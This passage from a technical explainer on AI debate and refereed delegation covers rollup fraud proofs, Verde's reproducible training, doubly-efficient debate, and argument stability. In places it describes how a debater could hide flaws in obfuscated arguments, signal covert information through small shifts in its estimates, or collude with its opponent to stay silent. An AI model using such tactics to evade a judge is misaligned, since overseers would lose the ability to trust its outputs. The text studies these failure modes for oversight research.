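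Cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly may eventually replace many of these disputes. Shoup estimates that proving an hour of Arbitrum's activity would cost about 0.75 ETH, less than answering ten false claims. Proving every hour, disputed or not, could cost as much as $14 million a year. Even so, MPost's *Optimism Partners With Succinct To Bring ZK Proving Across The Superchain* reports that Optimism's main network is preparing to adopt such proofs, which could shorten withdrawals from a week to minutes. Base, a rollup that holds about $12 billion, is making a similar change, according to CryptoPotato's *Coinbase's Ethereum Layer 2, Base to Upgrade to Zero-Knowledge Proofs via SP1*.

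### Who checks when fraud is rare

In all of these protocols, a dispute can start only after someone notices a false result. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that research on faster disputes usually assumes at least one honest party is watching.

A reward for finding errors may not be enough to keep people checking results, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Suppose it costs $1 to check a result, and one result in 100,000 is false. A checker would need a reward of at least $100,000 to break even on average. At Arbitrum's rate of about one result an hour, the checker would wait about eleven years on average to collect it. If the reward did attract enough checkers, fraud would become unprofitable, the errors would disappear, and the checkers would have no reason to continue.

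The computers that add transactions to a blockchain compete to be first, so checking others' additions puts them at a disadvantage. Some may skip the checks and build on invalid transactions. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* cites this dilemma as the cause of an incident on 4 July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole Bitcoin network.

Truebit's solution was to make the solver submit a wrong answer in about one task in a thousand and pay a jackpot to a checker who catches it. If a check costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000. The designers expected verification to add 500% to 5,000% to the cost of the computation, so a customer would pay between $6 and $51 for a $1 task. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed hiring several solvers instead and making each one prove that it had done the work. Each solver mixes a secret into the hashes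 of its machine states, so it can't copy another solver's hashes.

The rollups rely more on people who have their own money at stake. Arbitrum's BoLD proposes paying defenders only 1% of the deposits that attackers lose, because a larger reward might make honest parties waste money racing each other to answer. It describes the verifier's dilemma as unsolved and suggests that future versions could pay for "attention challenges", which test whether checkers are doing their job. Optimism's *Bond Incentives* assumes that the deposits defenders win will cover the cost of running the checking software and locking up money.

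A developer who uses debate for training avoids part of this problem by assigning an opponent to every claim and rewarding the opponent for winning.

### Verde and reproducible arithmetic

*Verde* applies refereed delegation to the training and use of neural networks. A client hires at least two companies to run the same training program, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement.

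The dispute has two phases. First, the referee finds the training step where the companies' results diverge. Each company saves checkpoints of the model during training and sends their hashes. With 20 checkpoints per round and 8,000 training steps, the first round narrows the dispute to 400 steps, the second to 20, and the third to one. Before each round after the first, the companies have to rerun the disputed steps to produce finer checkpoints, which adds less than 6% in total to the original computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints per round, the extra computation falls to about 1%, but the storage grows to a few terabytes.

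In the second phase, the referee looks for the first disputed operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Each company sends a hash covering the inputs and outputs of each operation. These hashes form the leaves of the hash tree whose root was the checkpoint hash, so a company can't change its account between phases. If the companies disagree about an operation's inputs or its place in the network, the referee can settle the dispute by checking the hashes or the client's specification. If they disagree only about its output, the referee reruns that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

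Verde has no deposits or deadlines, and leaves the question of how to pay the companies to future work. If all the companies lie, the referee accepts a wrong result.

The protocol also works only if honest companies get exactly the same numbers, which is hard to guarantee on different hardware. Suppose a computer rounds every sum to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but still round, and graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts that they may add in different orders. Even a tiny difference in the result produces a completely different hash, so the referee could wrongly conclude that an honest company lied.

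Verde's remedy is a software library called RepOps, which fixes the order of additions wherever it affects the result. For a matrix multiplication, the GPU can still compute many entries at once, but it has to add up the terms of each entry in a set order. The extra running time, compared with standard software, depends on the model and the GPU:

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
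|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two companies training the 1-billion-parameter model on the 40 GB A100 would together need about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need for a second company, but *Verde* estimates that they require at least 10,000 times the original computation. However, RepOps works only when each company uses a single GPU, and it supports only 32-bit numbers. Developers train large models on many GPUs, often with less precise numbers to save memory.

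*Verde* also discusses a method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh that calculates at higher precision and then rounds the results. The company training the model records which way it rounded close cases so that others can round them the same way. This adds only 20% to 40% to the training time of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but produces 18 megabytes of rounding records at every step.

### Fixed programs and human judgement

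So under the right conditions, telling the truth can be much cheaper than lying, even against an opponent with far more money. This is encouraging for debates about what a particular program does, such as the dispute over a function's output in the pull request example.

These dispute protocols depend on a fixed program, which has to be maintained even on a blockchain. Optimism's *Upgrade 18* explains that when the network's rules change, its Security Council has to approve a hash of the new program before the change takes effect, or the dispute system will break. Verde can settle whether a training run produced a particular model, but not whether that model gives good medical advice, because that question rests on human judgement, which has no such program. The success of these systems is therefore no evidence that an honest debater would win a dispute about a claim that rests on human judgement.

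## Doubly-efficient debate: requiring that honesty be affordable

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the fixed program of refereed delegation but let some steps be questions for a person. The program $M$ is a set of written instructions, and the judge oracle $O$ answers whatever the instructions leave to human judgement. One example is a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage must be correct, but no developer can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example.

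A drafter may also have bad intentions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws in which a few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. In a debate, an equally competent opposing lawyer would have the job of finding those phrases.

### The definition

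Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the completeness and soundness conditions from the first section and add three budgets. A $(P_{\text{time}}, V_{\text{time}}, q)$-debate protocol is a triple $(A, B, V)$ that meets both conditions, where:

- the honest $A$ and the honest $B$ each run in time $P_{\text{time}}$,
- the judge's procedure $V$ runs in time $V_{\text{time}}$,
- $V$ makes $q$ queries to $O$.

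The opponent's computation is unlimited. A protocol is doubly efficient if $P_{\text{time}}$ is polynomial in the length $n$ of the question, $V_{\text{time}}$ is linear in the length $l$ of a single query and at most linear in $n$, and $q$ grows more slowly than $n$ or, ideally, stays constant. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient.

This formalizes the wish that telling the truth should be easier than lying. The 2018 definition allows rules under which an honest debater can win only by searching $10^{30}$ cases, and the new one excludes them. It also excludes rules under which the honest debater wins only because the liar lacks computing power, since it gives the liar unlimited computing power. The recursive debate about the factors of RSA-2048 doesn't meet the new definition, because the honest $B$ would have to factor the number.

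Brown-Cohen and colleagues also express the definition in terms of games. For each question, the judge's procedure defines a zero-sum game in which a debater's payoff is its probability of winning. The debater on the correct side can always secure the larger payoff, even if it may only use strategies that run in time $P_{\text{time}}$. In Li and colleagues' terms, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. A developer who trains both systems by self-play therefore knows that an honest strategy that runs within this time limit exists, but not whether training will find it.

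The amount of human judgement needed during training depends only on $q$, however much the debaters compute. After training, the debate still runs, but without human judges. Users accept $A$'s answer unless $B$ points out a flaw.

### A debate about eight steps

Suppose the software team will ship a release only if at most one of its four error messages would confuse users. The program $M$ asks about each message in turn and keeps a count. The second and third messages are confusing, so the release should fail, but $A$ claims that it passes:

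| Step | Instruction | Correct transcript | $A$'s transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask whether message 1 is confusing | no | no |
| 2 | Update the count | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Ask whether message 2 is confusing | yes | yes |
| 4 | Update the count | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Ask whether message 3 is confusing | yes | **no** |
| 6 | Update the count | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | Ask whether message 4 is confusing | no | no |
| 8 | Update the count; pass if it is at most 1 | 2, fail | 1, pass |

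The first protocol uses the repeated halving from the PSPACE proof. Here $A$ says the count is 1 after step 4. That is correct, so $B$ disputes steps 5 to 8. $A$ says the count is still 1 after step 6. $B$ has run the program and knows that it should be 2, so it disputes steps 5 and 6. $A$ then says that the answer at step 5 was "no", and $B$ disputes that step. The judge asks a person about message 3, and $A$ loses.

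For any problem that a program can decide in $T$ steps with $S$ bits of memory, this protocol gives

$$P_{\text{time}} = O(T \log T), \qquad V_{\text{time}} = O(S \log T), \qquad q = O(1).$$

Each honest debater does about as much work as running $M$ once, times a factor of $\log T$ for keeping track of where the program is in its memory. The judge checks about $\log T$ states of $S$ bits each, then a single step, which takes at most one query to a person. The honest side always wins, so $c = 1$ and $s = 0$.

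In refereed delegation, the servers sent hashes of their states, which protected the client only from liars who couldn't find hash collisions. In this protocol, $A$ sends the states in full, which makes it safe against an unbounded liar but gives the judge more to read. If $M$ takes a billion steps and uses a gigabyte of memory, the judge reads about 30 gigabytes.

In a second protocol, $A$ writes out the whole transcript, $B$ names one step and the earlier entries it depends on, and the judge reads only those entries and checks the step. This reduces the judge's time to $O(l \log T)$. With questions of 1,000 characters and a billion steps, the judge reads roughly 30 kilobytes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues class this as cross-examination, although the protocol doesn't involve questioning a copy of a debater.

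$B$ can always safely point to the first entry that differs from the correct transcript, since everything that entry depends on is correct. $B$ can find it by running $M$ once and comparing the transcripts. Steps 6 and 8 in $A$'s transcript also differ from the correct ones, but both follow from what $A$ wrote earlier, because adding a "no" to a count of 1 leaves 1. $B$ would therefore lose if it pointed to step 6. If $A$ had answered honestly at step 5 and miscounted at step 6, the judge could have settled the dispute by arithmetic, without asking anyone.

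Only the number of human judgements is constant. A longer transcript needs longer addresses, so the amount the judge reads still grows with $\log T$. This is consistent with the logarithmic lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proved in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

### Why there is no room for obfuscation

In a recursive debate, $A$ can support a claim with subclaims that nobody has argued for. In this protocol, every entry is either a mechanical step or a question that a person can answer directly. If the agreed program looks for factors of RSA-2048 by trial division, $A$ has to write out every division instead of asserting that an interval contains no factors. This would take about $10^{308}$ entries, so the debate can't be carried out. If the agreed program is Fermat's test, the dispute is as easy to settle as it was in refereed delegation.

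Like the honest server there, $B$ does not need to understand how $A$ built its argument. It can always find a wrong entry by working through the list and predicting what a person would say, which takes about $T$ steps.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that this would require the coding system to document how and why every piece of code in the pull request works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They call this a significant sacrifice, because in a recursive debate the system would trace only the function that the reviewer asks about.

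The guarantee also relies heavily on the debaters' access to $O$, which lets them predict any human judgement perfectly in one step. Suppose instead that $B$'s predictions are 99% accurate, and a false argument contains a million human judgements, one of them wrong. $B$ would then disagree with $A$ at about 10,000 places, nearly all of them false alarms, and would have little idea which one to attack. So a flaw could stay hidden in a fully written argument too, if $B$ had no further way to check these disagreements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debate with an only approximately correct oracle as an open problem.

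### When people disagree

People often disagree about questions such as whether an error message is confusing, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the model to a random oracle, which in effect picks a person at random for each query and returns their answer. This makes the output of $M$ random too. $A$ claims that $M$ outputs 1 with probability at least $\frac{2}{3}$, and $B$ disputes this. If $B$ is right, the probability is below $\frac{1}{3}$.

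The debaters can only estimate how people would answer, and over a long program many small errors might add up to a large one. The theorem therefore limits how strongly the result may depend on individual answers. A program $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at $O$ if, for every other oracle $O'$,

$$\sup_x \left|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1] - \Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K \sup_z \left|\Pr[O(z)=1] - \Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|,$$

where $\sup$ stands for the largest value over all questions $x$ or all queries $z$. So if the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most $\delta$ on every query, the probability that $M$ outputs 1 shifts by less than $K\delta$.

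Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population. Suppose a thousand people each answer a yes-or-no question. If $M$ outputs the answer of one person picked at random, its probability of outputting "yes" is the average of theirs. Shifting everyone's probability of saying "yes" by 0.1 percentage points changes that average by at most 0.1 points, so $K$ is about 1. Now suppose $M$ outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If everyone is certain to say "no", the number is never odd. If each person instead says "yes" with probability 0.1%, the number is odd 43% of the time, so $K$ has to be more than 430. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the second statistic almost meaningless for fuzzy judgements, because one mistaken answer reverses it.

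The debate goes through the steps of $M$ in order. At each step:

1. $A$ states a probability $\hat p$ that the next bit is 1, given the transcript so far.
2. Each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part.
3. If the result is at most $\hat p$, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. $B$ may stop the debate and dispute $\hat p$. The judge then puts the question to many people, and $A$ wins only if the share who say "yes" is close enough to $\hat p$.

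If $B$ never stops the debate, the last bit decides it. The shared random number prevents either side from choosing the answers. For example, with $\hat p = 0.75$ and contributions of 0.70 and 0.55, the sum is 1.25. Dropping the integer part leaves 0.25, which is below $\hat p$, so the bit is 1. As long as one side picks its number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random, whatever the other side does. Separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, so neither side can adjust its number to the other's.

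In an example from the paper, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The program is a plan for reviewing the literature, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. $A$ estimates that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in a particular study. If $B$ disputes this, the judge only has to decide whether about three quarters of people would see a flaw, not whether the study is flawed.

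How close is close enough? The proof sets $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$, and the judge accepts an error of less than $1/(4d)$. $B$ will catch a large lie. Smaller errors have the same effect as running $M$ with a slightly different oracle, one that differs from $O$ by less than $1/d$ on every query. By the Lipschitz condition, this moves the final probability by less than $K/d$, which is at most $\frac{1}{150}$. After adding the chances of unlucky samples, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get completeness $\frac{3}{5}$ and soundness $\frac{2}{5}$, with

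$$P_{\text{time}} = O(K^2 T \log T), \qquad V_{\text{time}} = O(K^2 + l \log T), \qquad q = O(K^2).$$

Any program with $T$ steps is $K$-Lipschitz for some $K$ proportional to $T$, but the theorem saves human effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Ideally, $K$ doesn't grow with $T$.

Even then, the judge draws $192\,d^2 \ln 100$ samples, which for $K = 1$ comes to about 20 million human judgements to settle one dispute. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this a lot, because when $K = 1$ the gap between $\frac{1}{3}$ and $\frac{2}{3}$ leaves room for errors far larger than $\frac{1}{150}$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified a version of the theorem, with different constants, in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs. As published, the result shows that the number of judgements need not grow with the length of the argument, but it doesn't show that the number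 is small.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that the tolerance also lets a debater vary its estimates within the permitted error and still win. It might, for instance, nudge them up or down to signal something unrelated to the question. Each nudge conveys very little, but they show that the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they propose also checking for persistent deviations over several rounds, which requires more work from the judge. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the verdict is probably correct.

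### Supplying a witness

Both versions so far require someone to write the program in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a debater who proposes a solution and then defends it. $A$ presents a witness $w$, and the two sides debate whether $M$ accepts $x$ together with $w$. If the claim is true, the honest $A$ presents a valid witness and wins as before. If it is false, every witness fails the check, and $B$ shows where the check fails.

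The researcher could then just ask whether caffeine improves learning. $A$'s witness would be a research plan with a justification for each step. The program would check that every step and its justification is clearly correct, then carry out the plan.

The costs are the same as without a witness:

| Version | Honest debater | Judge | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | unbounded | polynomial in $n$ | polynomial in $T$ |
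| Fixed answers, halving | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(S \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Fixed answers, full transcript | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(l \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Random answers | $O(K^2 T \log T)$ | $O(K^2 + l \log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

With fixed answers, the witness version covers every problem in $\mathrm{NP}^O$. With random answers, it covers the problems in $\mathrm{MA}^O$ that have a $K$-Lipschitz checker. Polynomial-time debaters can't go beyond $\mathrm{MA}^O$ in this model, so the theorems are close to the best possible in it.

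The debater's budget doesn't include the search for $w$. If a peaceful seating plan exists but $A$ can't find it, $A$ loses a debate about a true claim. A loss therefore shows that this witness was bad, but it is weak evidence about the original question unless there is reason to think $A$ would have found a good witness if one existed.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. The definition here doesn't require equal capability, since the liar can be far more powerful than the honest debater as long as the honest one can run $M$ and predict human judgements. But the theorems do assume that one debater is honest, so they guarantee nothing if $B$ stays silent about a flaw it has seen, perhaps because the two systems are colluding.

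### The length of an argument that people can judge

The amount of work in each case depends on $T$, the number of steps in an argument that people could check. An AI system may reach the same answer in far fewer steps, $t$, that no person can assess. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* examines how much larger $T$ can be than $t$. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so $T$ should be at most polynomial in $t$.

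But that polynomial could be $n^{100}$. A computation that takes the AI ten steps might take $10^{100}$ steps in a form that people can judge. An honest debater would still have a polynomial-time strategy, but no computer could carry it out. The post's more realistic example is a learned rule of thumb, which needs an argument about as long as the training data for people to be able to judge it.

So the theorems cover questions that people could settle by working through a complete written argument, if the debaters can feasibly write that argument and the result doesn't depend on tiny differences in how people judge it. These may include a literature review that follows a fixed plan, a contract with a justification for every clause, or a seating plan that someone has already found. Perfect play in Go doesn't qualify, because no one knows a short proof that a move is best. A reviewer's hunch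 about some code, drawn from thousands of similar programs, qualifies only if the reviewer can turn it into an argument of manageable length.

Questions that people tend to get wrong are also a problem, because the protocol determines what $M$ would output using human answers, including the wrong ones. Random disagreement is harmless if $M$ is robust, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some subset of the queries incorrectly.

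An obvious way to reduce the debaters' work is to write out less. Suppose an AI's computation has $t$ steps, and justifying any one of them to a person takes another $t$. The full human-judgeable transcript has $t^2$ steps, or a trillion if $t$ is a million. $A$ could instead write down only its own $t$ steps, let $B$ pick one, and then justify that step alone, for a total of $2t$ steps, or two million. With $k$ levels, $A$ would write about $kt$ steps instead of $t^k$. But $B$ must then choose a step before anyone has written its justification, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

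## Recursion depth and arguments that survive small errors

In a recursive debate, a debater who can't tell which branch contains the flaw has to guess at every level. If the tree has $q$ subclaims per level and one false leaf, only one subclaim at each level leads to that leaf, so a random guess is right with probability $1/q$. Reaching the flaw takes $d$ right guesses in a row, which happens with probability $q^{-d}$. With five subclaims per level and six levels, that is

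$$5^{-6} = \frac{1}{15{,}625}.$$

Every further level divides the probability by five, so at depth 10 it is about 1 in 9.8 million.

### What so rare a win means for training

Suppose a developer trains $A$ on debates of depth 6 in which $B$ can only guess. A true argument wins every time, and a false one wins 15,624 times out of 15,625, so $A$ earns almost the same reward for a false argument as for a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a positive gap in reward is not enough for efficient training, because the developer needs about $q^d$ debates on average to see one in which $B$ catches a flaw. After 1,000 debates about false claims, there is a 94% chance that $B$ has caught nothing.

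Mistakes by the judge make this worse. If the judge gets 1% of leaves wrong, $B$ wins about 156 of every 15,625 debates because of judge error and one because the argument is flawed. Judge errors are just as common when the argument is true, so measuring the difference in $A$'s average reward between true and flawed arguments would take several million debates.

The odds of finding a flaw improve if false arguments have to contain more of them. Suppose $A$ claims that all five subclaims are true at every level, and the aggregator is majority vote instead of AND. A claim is then false only if at least three of its five subclaims are false. A random guess picks a false subclaim with probability at least $\frac{3}{5}$, so six guesses reach a false leaf with probability at least $(\frac{3}{5})^6$, or about 1 in 21, even though the tree still has 15,625 leaves. The chance of finding a flaw therefore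 depends less on the number of leaves than on how many errors it takes to change the result at each level.

### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number $\rho$. An aggregator is $\rho$-stable if the aggregate is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$.

In symbols, let $f$ be the aggregator for a particular claim, $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_q)$ a list of answers to its subclaims, and $z'$ a random list that may differ from $z$. Then $f$ is $\rho$-stable at $z$ if, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and every distribution of $z'$,

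$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \epsilon \;\text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[f(z') \neq f(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

The condition limits only how often each answer is wrong on its own. The errors may be correlated in any way, and this makes a large difference. The table shows how often the aggregate is wrong when all five subclaims are true and each answer is wrong 10% of the time:

| How the errors fall | AND | Majority |
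|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| All five at once | 10% | 10% |
| One at a time, never together | 50% | 0% |
| Always three at a time | 17% | 17% |

Errors do the most damage to AND when they are spread out, because each one then spoils a separate case. They do the most damage to majority vote in groups of three, because a smaller group changes nothing and a larger one uses more errors than necessary. These patterns spoil 50% of cases for AND and $\frac{1}{6}$ for majority vote, the most that any pattern can, so $\rho$ is 5 for AND and $\frac{5}{3}$ for majority vote.

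The 2025 version of the paper defined stability using the conditional probability of each answer given the others. In 2026, Chen, Li and Xun found that this caused an error in the main theorem and corrected it with the definition above. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take $z$ to be the correct answers, while Li and colleagues take it to be the answers that $A$ claims. The two lists are the same if $A$ is honest.

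Errors can grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, so an error of $\epsilon$ at the leaves can become $\rho^d\epsilon$ at the root. Conversely, suppose $A$'s claim at the root is false and $A$ hides the flaws at random. If every level is $\rho$-stable, some leaf is false with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, however $A$ distributes the flaws. The protocols in the next two sections therefore need a number of debates that grows with $\rho^d$ instead of $q^d$.

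### Fractional block sensitivity

Computing $\rho$ requires knowing which combinations of errors change the result. A set $S$ of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in $S$ reverses $f(z)$. When all five subclaims are true, any single subclaim is a sensitive block for AND, and any three form a sensitive block for majority vote.

The fractional block sensitivity of $f$ at $z$ is the largest total weight one can put on the sensitive blocks without overloading any subclaim:

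$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \max \sum_{S} w_S \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_S \ge 0, \quad \sum_{S \ni i} w_S \le 1 \;\text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits the definition to Tal (2013) and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2016). If every weight must be 0 or 1, the program gives the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, which is ordinary block sensitivity. For majority vote over five true subclaims, the ordinary version gives 1, because any two groups of three overlap. The fractional version gives $\frac{5}{3}$, by putting a weight of $\frac{1}{6}$ on each of the ten groups of three.

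Every linear program has a dual, which approaches the same optimum from the other side. Here the dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \min \sum_{i} t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i \in S} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive block } S.$$

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the original program as packing and its dual as hitting. The packing program fits in as many sensitive blocks as possible. The hitting program assigns the subclaims as little total weight as possible while keeping the weight in every sensitive block at least 1.

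Any weights that satisfy the constraints obey

$$\sum_S w_S \;\le\; \sum_S w_S \sum_{i \in S} t_i \;=\; \sum_i t_i \sum_{S \ni i} w_S \;\le\; \sum_i t_i.$$

So if someone finds a packing and a hitting with the same total, that total must be the answer to both programs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that fractional block sensitivity is the smallest valid $\rho$. Take any distribution of errors, and let $w_S$ be the probability that the wrong answers are exactly those in $S$. Subclaim $i$ is wrong with probability $\sum_{S \ni i} w_S$, which is at most $\epsilon$. The aggregate is wrong with probability $\sum_S w_S$, summed over the sensitive blocks. Dividing the weights by $\epsilon$ gives a valid packing, so the aggregate is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{fbs}_z(f)$. Conversely, multiplying the weights of the best packing by a small enough $\epsilon$ and assigning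 the leftover probability to no errors gives a distribution that reaches this bound.

### Three examples

In an **AND over $q$ true subclaims**, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. A weight of 1 on each block is a valid packing with total $q$, and a weight of 1 on each subclaim is a valid hitting with the same total. So $\rho = q$, the largest value possible for an aggregator of width $q$.

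**A majority of 99 papers, with 66 claimed true.** "True" here means that the paper is correct and supports the conclusion. To overturn the majority, 17 of the 66 would have to be false, leaving 49. For the hitting, put a weight of $\frac{1}{17}$ on each of the 66 papers. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so it has a weight of at least 1. For the packing, arrange the 66 papers in a circle and put a weight of $\frac{1}{17}$ on each run of 17 neighbours. There are 66 runs, and each paper is in 17 of them, so no paper carries more than 1. Both totals are

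$$\rho = \frac{66}{17} \approx 3.9.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues give 4 for a two-thirds majority, which is the limit for a very large number of papers.

Suppose a claim depends on a majority of 99 papers being true, and exactly 50 are claimed true. Changing any one of those 50 to false removes the majority. Each is a sensitive block by itself, as in an AND, so $\rho = 50$.

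The aggregator is the same in both majority examples, so $\rho$ depends on the answers too. With $k$ of the 99 papers claimed true, and $k$ at least 50, the same calculation gives $\rho = k/(k-49)$:

| Papers claimed true | False papers needed to overturn the result | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

These differences compound over six levels. A tree of width 99 and depth 6 has about 940 billion leaves. If every level is a majority, $\rho^d$ is about 3,400 when 66 of the 99 children are claimed true and 15.6 billion when 50 are.

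But a low $\rho$ does not make the majority claim easy to prove. To be certain, a checker has to confirm 50 true papers whether the majority is two-thirds or narrow. Complexity theorists call a set of answers that settles the result a certificate, and *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) calls the value of the dual program fractional certificate complexity. The fractional version measures how hard it is to find an error by sampling. If the two-thirds majority is false, a paper picked at random from the 66 is false with probability at least $\frac{17}{66}$, or about 26%. If the narrow majority is false, the probability may be only 2%.

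### A transcript is one long AND

Halving a transcript of $T$ steps repeatedly, as in refereed delegation, gives a tree of width 2 and depth $\log_2 T$. Every split is an AND, because a stretch of steps is correct only if both halves are. So $\rho = 2$, which looks very stable, but

$$\rho^d = 2^{\log_2 T} = T.$$

For a program of a billion steps, a debater with no idea where the error is would need about a billion debates. Splitting the transcript into more parts makes the tree shallower but raises $\rho$, so the number of debates stays the same. With 32 parts per level, a program of $2^{30}$ steps needs only six levels, but $32^6$ is still $2^{30}$.

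Refereed delegation can use this tree because the honest server has run the program and can tell which half contains the error. Without that knowledge, stability doesn't help when $A$'s argument is a plain transcript. $A$ would need a different argument for the same conclusion, one that doesn't depend on every step being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require only that $A$ can find one such argument, even if many unstable ones exist. They accept that for some problems, every argument $A$ can find may be unstable.

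### Which arguments are stable?

Arguments that pool evidence tend to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give empirical science and legal arguments as examples, along with the case of a drug found effective in two thirds of studies. In the pull request example, $A$ could offer a large set of tests instead of a chain of reasoning about the code. $B$ might doubt that any single test proves much, but the tests could still be convincing together.

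Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because one false step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that their protocol rules out "delicate, yet correct arguments", by which they mean proofs and other long conjunctions.

They, like Li and colleagues, defend this restriction by arguing that people should be suspicious of any argument that rests on many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is slightly off. The arithmetic supports this argument. For the bound $\rho^d\epsilon$ to guarantee a conclusion with 90% confidence in the AND tree of width 5 and depth 6, the probability of error at each leaf can be at most 0.1 in 15,625, or about 6 in a million. With majority votes over five true subclaims, the limit is about 1 in 200. A careful person might meet the 1-in-200 limit on simple questions, but hardly anyone could meet the 6-in-a-million limit on questions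 of judgement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention an optimistic hope that every relevant problem is either a precise one, as in mathematics, where debaters could supply machine-checked proofs, or a fuzzy one with stable arguments. But the long, fragile physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied don't fit easily into either class, because they were in ordinary language and people had to judge their steps.

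Some safety claims are inherently delicate. For example, the claim that a pull request opens no security hole is false if a single line opens one. A majority vote over a hundred tests would be a stable but invalid aggregator, because all hundred could pass while the code still had a hole. To make the argument stable, $A$ would need evidence about the code as a whole, such as the record of a tool that has reliably found similar holes.

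*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In the comments, Barnes wrote that the new protocol should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are, because it doesn't solve the examples in the original post. She doubted that debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. Her counterexample, which she credited to Christiano, was unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without seeing translated texts. But she allowed that such cases might be rare, and that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

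Barnes also thought the 2025 version of the definition excluded every argument in which errors accumulate, because she understood it to require that a claim's error be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of $\rho$, so it permits conjunctions even though they increase the error. Joining five subclaims with AND at one level multiplies the error by five, which is acceptable in an argument that otherwise pools evidence, but twenty such levels would increase the error too much.

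Replying to a question about which claims lack stable arguments, Barnes noted that stability trades off against compactness. Irving added that $A$ must also be able to answer every subclaim. Otherwise, one could always rewrite a problem algebraically so that it had plenty of independent evidence, even if $A$ could evaluate none of it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving proved, for the 2025 definition, that enough independent evidence always yields a stable argument, but they left open whether a person given three pieces of evidence could accurately tell if they were independent. The corrected definition allows any correlation, so a majority of 66 papers has the same $\rho$ even if all of them use the same data set. However, stability only limits how much errors grow. If the shared data set has a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion does too, no matter how many papers $A$ adds.

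There is little evidence on how often debaters can find stable arguments. Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof and the judge would not, so they would have to argue about which proof is more natural. He said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that setting.

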